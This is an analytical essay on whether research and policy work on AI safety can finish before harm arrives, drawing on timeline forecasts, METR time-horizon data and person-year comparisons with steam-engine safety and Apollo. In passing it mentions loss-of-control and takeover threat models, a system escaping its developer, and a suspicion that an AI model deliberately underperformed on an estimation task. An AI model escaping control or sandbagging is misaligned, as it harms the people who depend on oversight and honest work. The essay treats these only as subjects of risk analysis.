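# Is Thirty Years of Funded Work Enough to Solve Long-Term Technological Risks?

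## What the question asks and where the thirty years come from

Long-term technological risks are harms that strike, or become impossible to prevent, years or decades after people start using a technology. Some build up so gradually that nobody treats them as urgent. Others fall mainly on people who never shared in the profits. Preventing such a harm takes research to find a remedy, then politics to get governments or companies to agree on it and use it. The worry is that all this may finish too late to help. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a leading example, and the figure of thirty years has come up in arguments about it for decades.

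### The basic test

*Time to harm* is the number of years left in which action can still prevent the harm. It may run out well before anyone can see the harm. Suppose a company has built a dangerous AI system but keeps it contained on its own computers. Nobody has been harmed yet, but rivals are months away from building the same system, nobody knows how to make it safe, and persuading the rivals to stop would take years. The time to harm has already run out, although the harm itself may be years away.

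*Research time* is the number of years needed to find a solution that works. *Decision time* is the number of years needed to agree on that solution, make it binding and put it into use. Decision time includes putting the solution into use because a treaty protects nobody until factories, laboratories or data centres change what they do.

If the politicians wait for the researchers to finish, the test is simple addition:

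research time + decision time < time to harm

If a problem needs 15 years of research and then 12 years of decisions, the whole programme lasts 27 years. With a deadline 30 years away, it finishes three years early. With a deadline 20 years away, the solution comes into force seven years late, even though the researchers had a working solution five years before the deadline.

The two kinds of work can overlap. A government can set up a regulator, train inspectors or settle who will pay before anyone knows exactly what the remedy will be, and each year of overlap takes a year off the total. If half the decision time, six years, runs alongside the research, the programme takes 21 years and misses the 20-year deadline. It would need more than seven years of overlap to succeed. The total cannot fall below the longer of the two times, which is 15 years in this example, and few programmes will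 get near that limit because some decisions cannot be made until the solution is finished. Lawmakers who decide before the results are in may also bind everyone to a remedy that does not work.

Nobody knows any of these numbers exactly, and for AI nobody knows them even roughly. The test is therefore how likely the work is to finish before the harm occurs, and averages are a poor guide to that. If the time to harm is equally likely to be 10 years or 50, the average is 30. The 27-year programme then appears to pass, but it has a 50% chance of finishing too late.

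The chance of failure also depends on whether slow research and slow decisions tend to occur together. Suppose research takes either 10 or 20 years and decisions take either 8 or 16, with even odds in each case, so that the averages are still 15 and 12. With a fixed deadline of 30 years, the programme fails only when research takes 20 years and decisions take 16. That happens one time in four if the two are independent, and one time in two if slow research always goes with slow decisions. Delays probably do occur together to some degree, since legislators find it hard to agree on a remedy that experts are still disputing. Even odds of failure might be tolerable for a nuisance, but hardly for anything that could kill millions of people.

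Time also passes whether or not anybody is paying for the work. If the money takes five years to arrive, the 27-year programme finishes in year 32, which is why the question is about thirty years of *funded* work.

### Two kinds of harm that use up the time

*Slow-acting harm* is damage that accumulates or stays hidden for years before people recognise it. For example, a pipe leaking behind a bathroom wall can rot the joists while the tiles still look fine, and by the time the floor sags the owner needs a carpenter as well as a plumber. This kind of harm leaves less time for research, because nobody funds research on a problem they haven't noticed. If a harm leaves 30 years for action and eight pass before anyone notices it, 22 remain, and the 27-year programme finishes five years too late.

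It can use up time at the end too. Accumulated damage persists after people stop adding to it, so they may have to stop long before the total becomes dangerous. People also get used to gradual change, because they compare each year with the one before and the difference is always small.

*Antisocial harm* is damage that falls on people other than those who gain from the technology, so those able to stop it have little private reason to. For example, a household that burns damp wood in its stove gets the warmth, while much of the smoke goes to the neighbours. The household could stop tomorrow but would gain nothing by it, and the neighbours, who would gain, have no control over the stove. They need a rule, which means persuading a council, and the stove's owner may well argue to the council that the smoke is harmless.

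This kind of opposition lengthens decision time and leaves less room for research. If it adds four years to the 12 in the example, a 30-year deadline leaves the researchers 14 years instead of 18, which is less than the 15 they need.

### The terms of the AI case

*AI safety* is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including both technical research and policy. *Alignment* is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. This distinction loosely matches the one in the test, since finding an alignment method that works takes research time, and getting every developer in every country to use it takes decision time.

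The most serious risks in this field are *existential*, meaning that they could lead to human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One such risk is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, experts disagree widely about how likely this is, but managing it could still require substantial preparation in advance. Years of preparation may therefore have to begin while experts still disagree about whether the danger is real.

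Forecasters use several terms for the level of AI they are forecasting. *Transformative AI* is AI able to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives other markers of the same threshold: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. He chose this threshold because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be seriously disrupted. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Many writers place *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI at roughly the human level across most tasks, between today's systems and superintelligence.

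*AI timelines* are forecasts of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers planning a route can talk sensibly about both, even though none of them will be able to name the step on which they entered the cloud. Because the levels have no sharp boundaries, two people who give different dates may partly be describing different things.

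AI could be slow-acting in the test's sense, since the last useful date for action may pass without any visible damage. It is only partly antisocial, because an AI company's staff would not escape an extinction, but a company that moves faster keeps most of the gain and spreads the added danger over everybody. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories described "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone, and wrote that society may need the option to "buy time". In the test's terms, they want a way to lengthen the time to harm because they doubt that the rest of the work will be finished within it.

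### Thirty years as a planning horizon

The thirty-year figure is older than the present debate. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also cited the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years.

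The version that entered planning came from a survey. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040. Among the 29 respondents from the group of the hundred most cited AI researchers, the median date was 2050.

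Ord turned these dates into a planning horizon in July 2014. His essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* takes 2040 and 2050 and concludes that "something like 25 to 35 years" (a midpoint of thirty) remained before most of the risk from AI would occur.

The survey supports the range less firmly than the round figure suggests. The earlier date depends a good deal on attendees of two conferences on AGI, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Their median was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups fell between 2048 and 2050. More seriously, respondents thought the machine had an even chance of arriving before the median date. They gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, only eight years after Ord wrote, and a 90% chance by 2075. Someone who read their answers as "thirty years" and planned a 27-year programme would have accepted close to even odds of finishing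 too late.

The last date for useful action could also fall before or after the arrival of such a machine. It may fall before, for the reasons that apply to any time to harm. But the median respondent gave human-level machines only a 10% chance of becoming superintelligent within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty. If the worst harm needs superintelligence, the deadline could be well after 2050.

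People who thought the subject premature used the thirty-year figure differently. In the essay *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, describes the debate before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. People with "short timelines" argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive in as little as 10 or 20 years, and that preparations should begin because they could take years or decades. People with "long timelines" replied that there was no evidence AI would become very advanced any time soon, say within the next thirty years, and that attention should go to present problems such as bias and surveillance. Toner thinks this was a sensible disagreement.

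By the basic test, though, the reply was incomplete, because it gave an estimate of the time to harm but not of the time the work would take. If harm is thirty years away and research and decisions together need 27 years, the work has to start within three years to finish in time. If they need 35, it is already late. The long-timelines conclusion follows only if preparation is quick, and the other side said it might take decades.

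Round time horizons in this field also deserve some suspicion. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that both experts and non-experts most often chose dates 15 to 25 years ahead. The research group AI Impacts later edited the data and reported, in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, that experts and non-experts looked fairly different, but that most groups still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. If forecasts stay about the same distance away whatever year they are made, they probably reflect habit more than evidence.

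But that habit was never universal. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s in which the most common answer was more than fifty years. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of those who answered thought that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than fifty years away, and another 41% said such machines would never come. Thirty years was a common figure among people who took the prospect seriously enough to plan for it, which much of the field did not.

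Most forecasts have since shortened, some to a year or two, though the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) still expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. Thirty years is therefore now a generous allowance for AI, but it is still a useful length to test because a programme that cannot finish in thirty years will also miss any earlier deadline, unless something speeds up the research or the decisions.

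## Estimating when the harm arrives

The basic test requires the probability that a given number of years remain, which forecasters seldom publish. Most give a median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Some add an 80% interval, whose ends are the dates by which they put the chance at 10% and 90%. From those three dates, readers can roughly estimate the chance that 5, 10 or 30 years remain.

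### From dates to probabilities

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord forecast when transformative AI will arrive. His median is 2038, twelve years after he wrote, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He therefore thinks there is a 90% chance that at least 3 years remain before it arrives, a 50% chance that at least 12 do, and a 10% chance that at least 100 do.

We can estimate the chances for the years between the forecast's dates by fitting a curve. Forecasts of this kind have a long tail of late dates, so it makes sense to measure time on a logarithmic scale, where going from 3 years to 12 is the same distance as going from 12 to 48. Each side of the median can then be half of a normal (bell-shaped) curve, with its own width. Ord's forecast has a median of 12 years and a 10% chance of more than 100 years, and the distance between those dates is ln(100/12), or 2.12. A tenth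 of a normal curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so one standard deviation on the late side is 2.12 ÷ 1.28, or about 1.65. Thirty years is ln(30/12), or 0.92, beyond the median, which is a little over half a standard deviation. Since 29% of a normal curve lies further out than that, Ord's forecast implies a 29% chance that transformative AI is more than thirty years away.

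The same method gives a 21% chance that the harm arrives within five years. Ord's figure is about 20%, which suggests the curve is roughly right.

Ord also reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading proponent of early dates. Kokotajlo forecast a different event, the arrival of an AI system "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Such a system could exist for a while before it changed much outside the company that built it. His median was 2030. His most likely year was 2028, though he put the chance of the system arriving by then at only 27%. He gave about a 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away.

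The table shows the chance, counting from 2026, that each event is still more than the stated number of years off.

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: transformative AI | 79% | 57% | 29% |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord gives it: AI as good as top experts | 44% | 26% | 8% |

We can also turn these figures into a *hazard rate*, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Ord's averages nearly 5% a year over the first five years and about 1.5% a year between years 30 and 100. Kokotajlo's averages about 15% a year over the first five. Both men put most of the danger early, so a decade without transformative AI would improve the outlook for the next one. After such a decade, Ord's curve gives about even odds of another twenty years without it. Such a decade wouldn't show that Ord had been wrong, since he gave it a better than even chance.

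The rows differ partly because the two men disagree about AI and partly because they were forecasting different things. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that when someone's forecast is only a few years out, changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median. She counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress, a figure she calls "pretty arbitrary".

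### Revisions in the second half of 2026

Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. A few years ago his median for AI able to do 99% of remote jobs was 2027, and he later pushed it back. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he works with, then moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

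The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. Days earlier, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, which is essentially the milestone in the second row of the table. On these numbers, the chance of having even fourteen more months before that milestone is between one in three and two in three.

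There are reasons not to plan on those figures alone. The AI Futures Project explained in August that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with nobody deliberately slowing it, so a planner who thinks governments may intervene should expect somewhat later dates. The project also names METR's report as its biggest single source, and that report concerned one company, which redacted much of the evidence. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's own model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one the project now infers. Either the model was badly off or METR's estimate is too high, and neither possibility supports trusting precise dates.

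The recent forecasting record counts against dismissing them, though. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts and Todd had also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

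In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the new dates move in the right direction but worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. By contrast, the median forecast for AGI among the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is still 2050, which would put the chance of having thirty years before AGI at a little under one half.

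The revisions affect the five-year column most. A programme that needs five years now looks much less likely to finish in time than it did in the spring. The thirty-year column changes by fewer percentage points because Kokotajlo's figure there was only 8% before the revisions.

### What METR's time horizon measures

Much of the argument about dates draws on a measure called the *time horizon*, which METR introduced in March 2025. Its researchers, including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and fail more often on longer ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, it was about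 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

A horizon of 50 minutes means that the task takes a person 50 minutes, though the model may finish it in two.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

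Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times 27 hours, so reaching it takes a little over six doublings. At the new pace, the best models would get there in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028, compared with the middle of 2030 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

Errors in the horizons hardly affect such dates. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this kind of uncertainty in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every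 version of the analysis.

Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple is not always equally hard, either. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was probably easier for this reason. The latest growth is well above that range, so this effect cannot explain it.

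Getting from a time horizon to a date for any harm is much harder. The AI Futures Project once used the time horizon to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. By August 2026 it preferred other methods, partly because nobody knows what horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project now relies most on how much faster programmers work with AI. In Kokotajlo's simple version, programmers today work twice as fast as they would without AI, the extra speed doubles every five months, and an automated coder arrives when they work 20 times as fast. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times their speed without AI, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months from August. All the methods gave similar dates, though the same people chose the inputs for each.

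The tasks also leave out much of what a researcher or an official does. The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration in other measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models by trial and error. Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the 3.6-month figure does not measure how fast.

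In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He used a success threshold of 80% instead of 50% and matched the figures model by model. The horizons he extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grow as fast as METR's, they will reach any given length about a year and a half later.

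Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the estimated dates could move many years later. However, four months is a short record, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

### The case for a slower clock

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, is one of the best-known defenders of later dates. Ord gives Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work as 2045. Erdil's median for "full automation" was 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation with Kokotajlo that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recorded in November 2026. The two milestones may not be identical, but Erdil's dates have moved earlier.

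Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on more than Patel had expected. They disagreed mainly about whether an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median leaves about 13 years, but a planner who fully trusts his estimates still faces about a 20% chance that the explosion comes within little more than two.

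The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument more on society than on AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they treat inventing AI methods, making products and deciding to use them as separate stages, each with its own speed limits. Companies may invent quickly, but hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise before they gain much, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society. Electricity was also a normal technology in their sense. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around the motors.

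In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) takes a similar view of the pace. He thinks that the AI revolution could last a century and that AI is still "a rounding error in everyday life".

Narayanan (2026) has since restated the argument with a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July 2026, he said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but does not worry much about it, and he doubts that any milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. Lifland and colleagues, however, think AI companies may reach such a discontinuity in 2027. Narayanan also acknowledged that AI is advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI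 research, and those are the fields where a discontinuity would begin.

Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests in November and said he was not surprised that models fell short on them.

How much slow adoption delays harm depends on the kind of harm. Mass unemployment cannot happen until employers use the technology, so if they take thirty years to adopt it, mass unemployment would take at least that long. But a dangerous system that escapes from its developer can do harm before any customer adopts it. Slow adoption does not delay that kind of harm, so its timing has to be estimated from the date of invention.

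Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the median outcome and have not tried to attach probabilities. A median several decades away is compatible with either a 2% or a 20% chance of disaster within five years, and those chances would justify very different budgets. Their argument is a good reason to prepare for harm that arrives late, but it can't show that early harm is unlikely enough to ignore.

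### When the harm builds up gradually

None of these forecasts gives the time to harm directly. Mowshowitz lists six things that people mean by timelines, from the development of a system with particular abilities to the death of everyone on Earth. One of them, the deadline in the basic test, is the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He thinks humanity is unlikely to pass it during 2027, but considers it a realistic possibility.

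In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk grows out of smaller harms, such as manipulation, mass surveillance, insecure infrastructure and economic disruption. These weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The deadline for preventing that collapse is the point when people can no longer repair the damage in time. It comes before the shock, and probably nobody will notice it passing.

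Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe one way this could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments serve people partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some leverage even where their votes count for little, but they lose it if AI does the work more cheaply. People without wages also have less influence as customers, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to anyone else. Those companies can use their wealth to shape the law, which speeds up the change. All this can happen without an AI system seizing power, and each step can look sensible to whoever takes it, because a firm that keeps its human staff may lose to competitors that replace theirs.

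The deadline for a remedy can fall years before the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that wages supply half of a government's revenue and that this share drops by two percentage points a year. Suppose too that voters can force through a remedy only while the share is above 20%, and that widespread poverty sets in at 10%. The poverty arrives in year 20, but voters lose the power to force through a remedy in year 15. If decisions take 12 years, as in the earlier example, researchers must have a remedy ready by year three, when wages still supply 44% of revenue and few people would see a problem.

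Nobody has measured the real thresholds, and the process may stop partway. Voters might notice in time. Faithful AI assistants would help people spot the danger and bargain over it, but they would also help a firm's owners replace their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest here, because this harm spreads only as fast as people adopt the technology. If adoption takes decades, people have longer to respond to the harm, but also longer to get used to it.

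A planner can allow for the point of no return by shifting the forecast. If the last useful date falls three years before transformative AI, Ord's 79% chance of having five years drops to 65%, because five years are available only if transformative AI is at least eight years away. His chance of having ten years drops from 57% to 48%, and his chance of having thirty drops only from 29% to 27%. If the harm is gradual and the deadline falls ten years after transformative AI, having ten years is almost certain and the chance of having thirty rises to 38%. The chance of having thirty years therefore depends less on exactly where the deadline falls than on whether AI advances quickly.

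### The error of planning for the median

The most common mistake with these forecasts is to treat the median as the deadline for the work, which accepts a 50% chance that the work will finish too late.

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within 15 years and a 50% chance within 30. To have a 90% chance of being in time, the planner needs people to be using the solution by year 15. If it takes five years to get from a first sketch to general use, the sketch has to exist by year 10. Research projects also tend to overrun, and if this one could take twice as long as planned, the planner has to aim for a sketch within five years, despite a median estimate of 30. A student four years from finishing a doctorate would have one year after graduating to produce it.

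Extending the curve to later dates as before shows that the cautious plan better withstands delays. If its five years of research take ten, people are using the solution in year 15, and the chance of being in time is 90%. A planner who aims at the median allows 25 years for research and five for putting the result into use. If that research also takes twice as long, people are using the solution in year 55, and the chance of being in time is about 13%.

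The argument allows five years to put a solution into use, which is optimistic compared with the earlier example, where decisions took 12 years. Allowing 12 would leave only three of the 15 years for research, or 18 months after halving. But the halving assumes a bad overrun as well as an early arrival, and the two may not happen together. It would be better to give research time its own probability distribution and calculate the chance that everything finishes in time.

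Another objection is that a solution found early may not work. Methods that researchers develop on weak AI systems may fail on strong ones, and nobody can test them properly until the strong ones exist. This is a good reason to expect revisions, and perhaps to save some of the effort for later. The objection applies less to political work that can start before the remedy is known.

Today's forecasts cause a worse problem. Ord's 10% date is only three years after he wrote. If putting a solution into use takes even five years, the research should have finished two years before he published. No programme of any size can then offer a 90% chance of success, so planners have to accept worse odds, shorten the work or delay the deadline.

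Slow projects can still be worth doing despite the worse odds. Ord discusses whether to write a book that would take about five years to have any effect. He sees a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book loses about a fifth of its expected value, which is a modest penalty if it is much better than the alternatives. The penalty grows with the delay. Based on the table, a project that takes thirty years to have an effect has to be worth about 2.7 times as much as one that takes five under Ord's forecast, and about 5.5 times as much under Kokotajlo's spring forecast. Some projects may be worth that much more, such as founding a research field that goes on to train hundreds of people.

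Planning only for the early dates would also be a mistake. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it depends on having time beyond 2027, or if it has no fallback in case the harm hasn't arrived by the end of that year.

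## Estimating how much research is needed

Forecasts of when AI will arrive cover only one side of the basic test. The other side starts with how long the research will take. Nobody has finished making a superintelligence safe, so there is no past example to measure, but researchers can compare the job with large projects that have been completed. They count the work in *person-years* (one person working full time for one year) and then have to convert the total into calendar years.

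### Steam engines, Moon rockets and AI safety

Chris Olah of Anthropic once drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP and impossible. P vs NP is an unsolved problem in mathematics that asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher in Cambridge, tried to put numbers on the scale in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, published on the forum LessWrong in March 2026.

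He asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, how much work had gone into making steam engines reasonably safe and into landing people on the Moon. The steam figures include only people who worked mainly on safety, while the rocket figures include all the engineering because safety was hard to separate from the rest.

| Project | Stage | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | Early inventors, 1700–1820 | 100–300 |
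| | Thermodynamics, 1820–1880 | 500–1,200 |
| | Safety research and codes, 1850–1900 | 2,000–8,000 |
| | Boiler inspectors, 1855–1900 | 10,000–20,000 |
| Rocketry | Early pioneers, 1903–1945 | 250–350 |
| | German V-2 programme, 1936–1945 | 3,000–5,250 |
| | US work after the war, 1945–1960 | 86,000–113,000 |
| | NASA and Apollo, 1958–1972 | 3.2–3.6 million |

Dearnaley estimates that steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over about 200 years, and that rocketry took 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years over 69 years. The NASA programmes at the end of that period account for about 97% of the rocketry total.

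For AI safety, Dearnaley started from the count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). McAleese listed the organisations he knew of and estimated that they employed about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people working on policy and other non-technical subjects. Dearnaley also wanted to include people who spend only part of their time on safety, so he asked several AI models to adjust the figures. He took their lowest and highest answers and added some theoretical work on how language models learn, which gave 3,600 to 27,000 person-years since 2001, with a middle value of about 10,000.

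He then looked at how far the other two fields had come after the same amount of work. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years in about 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and much of thermodynamics, and 10,000 in the 1880s, when the problem was nearly solved. Rocketry reached 3,600 in about 1945, when V-2s could carry explosives 200 miles, and 27,000 in about 1954, when most informed observers would have said that a Moon landing was decades or generations away.

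Dearnaley thinks AI safety is less advanced than steam-engine safety was at that point, but more advanced than rocketry was. He concludes that alignment probably needs more work than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo. He guesses that 10% of the work is done, or perhaps 20% leaving out the laborious detailed work that AI might do under supervision. He admits that this is a gut feeling, though he is fairly certain the figure is not 40%. If 10,000 person-years are 10% to 20% of the job, the whole job takes 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. His full range for the work so far gives a total of 18,000 to 270,000.

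### Five more years at two rates of growth

Dearnaley next projects the work five years ahead. The field has been growing by about 20% a year, and if it has done so for long enough, the total amount of work ever done grows at the same rate. After five years, the total would be 1.2^5, or about 2.5, times today's. If growth jumped to 50% a year, the field would have 7.6 times as many people after five years, but the total would reach only about four times today's, because most of the new people would join late in the period.

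| Yearly growth in staff | Total work after five years | Share done, if 10% now | Share done, if 20% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 times today's | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 4 times today's | 40% | 80% |

None of these reaches 100%. If the same calculation is extended at 20% growth, the field finishes in about 13 years if 10% of the work is done now, and in about nine if 20% is done. At 50% growth, it takes about seven and a half years and five and a half years, respectively.

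Dearnaley thinks the field could grow by 50% a year, since some start-ups grow that fast for several years. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose from 460 in summer 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later, and he believes money is scarcer than candidates or mentors. But at that rate the field would be 21 times its present size after seven and a half years, and few organisations could train people that quickly without the quality of the work falling.

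Toby Ord's forecast implies about an even chance that transformative AI is more than 13 years away. In his spring forecast, which was for a slightly different milestone, Daniel Kokotajlo put that chance at about one in five. Neither figure includes time for making decisions. If decisions took 12 years and began only when the research ended, the chance of finishing in time under Ord's forecast would drop to about one in three.

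### Weaknesses in the person-year estimates

The steam-engine arithmetic is loose. The rows in the table add up to 12,600 person-years at the low end, not 15,000. A note beside the inspectors' row gives 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, which would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years if all of them worked the whole time. The row's much lower figure may allow for a slow start, but the calculation isn't shown. With the larger figures, steam-engine safety would have taken 25,000 to 77,000 person-years in total.

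The AI models also gave different estimates of the size of the AI safety field. Opus estimated 4,500 to 12,000 person-years on one attempt, and ChatGPT estimated 12,000 to 26,000 on another. Dearnaley found no clear reason for the difference and considered whether one of the models was deliberately doing the task badly.

McAleese's count of 1,100 people allows a rough check. If the field has grown by 20% a year for a long time, it has done about 6,000 person-years of work. To have reached 10,000, it would need about 1,800 people now. One reader of McAleese's post inferred from his past revisions that he was probably undercounting by 50% to 100%, which would mean 1,650 to 2,200 people. McAleese replied that some of the revisions came from a change of method. His new method assumes that each organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded, which overstates the field's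 size in the early years. The middle value of 10,000 therefore looks reasonable, and 27,000 looks high.

The five-year projection multiplies a guessed percentage by a rate of growth and uses none of these numbers, so it would be the same if the field had done 1,000 person-years of work or 100,000. Better historical data would improve the projection only if it changed Dearnaley's guess.

The comparison also mixes research with boiler inspection, which makes up at least two-thirds of the steam-engine total. In the basic test, inspection counts as decision time because it puts a known solution into use. The research alone took roughly 2,600 to 9,500 person-years. AI safety may already have had more than that, and few people in the field would say that its research is finished. Based on research alone, alignment looks a good deal harder than steam-engine safety.

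A reader of Dearnaley's post also pointed out that a person-year achieves more now than it did in the nineteenth century, thanks to better tools and faster communication. Dearnaley answered that his 10% already allows for this, because he based it mostly on progress in the last five years. This defends his projection, but his comparison with steam-engine safety still needs adjusting. If a modern person-year is worth five nineteenth-century ones, AI safety has had the equivalent of 50,000 nineteenth-century person-years, more than he estimates steam-engine safety needed in total.

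Effort is an especially poor measure when a problem needs a new idea. Opus estimates that mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P vs NP in 55 years, which is less than the middle estimate for AI safety, and they still haven't solved it. Isaac Newton, by contrast, worked out the law of gravitation more or less alone. Dearnaley says that putting alignment in the same class as P vs NP is easier if you believe that much of today's work won't carry over to superintelligence, and that success depends on an abstract advance hardly anyone is pursuing. He doubts both. Safety in most fields, such as aviation and nuclear power, comes from adding one precaution after another, and he expects AI to be similar. But he can't rule out that alignment needs a theory we don't have yet, and he points out that nobody could have made boilers properly safe without most of thermodynamics.

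### Serial depth and the limits of hiring

Person-years convert easily into calendar years when people can divide the work. For example, fifty inspectors can check fifty boilers at once. But some research has to happen in order, because each step uses the result of the one before. *Serial depth* is the number of steps that must follow one another, and hiring more people does not reduce it.

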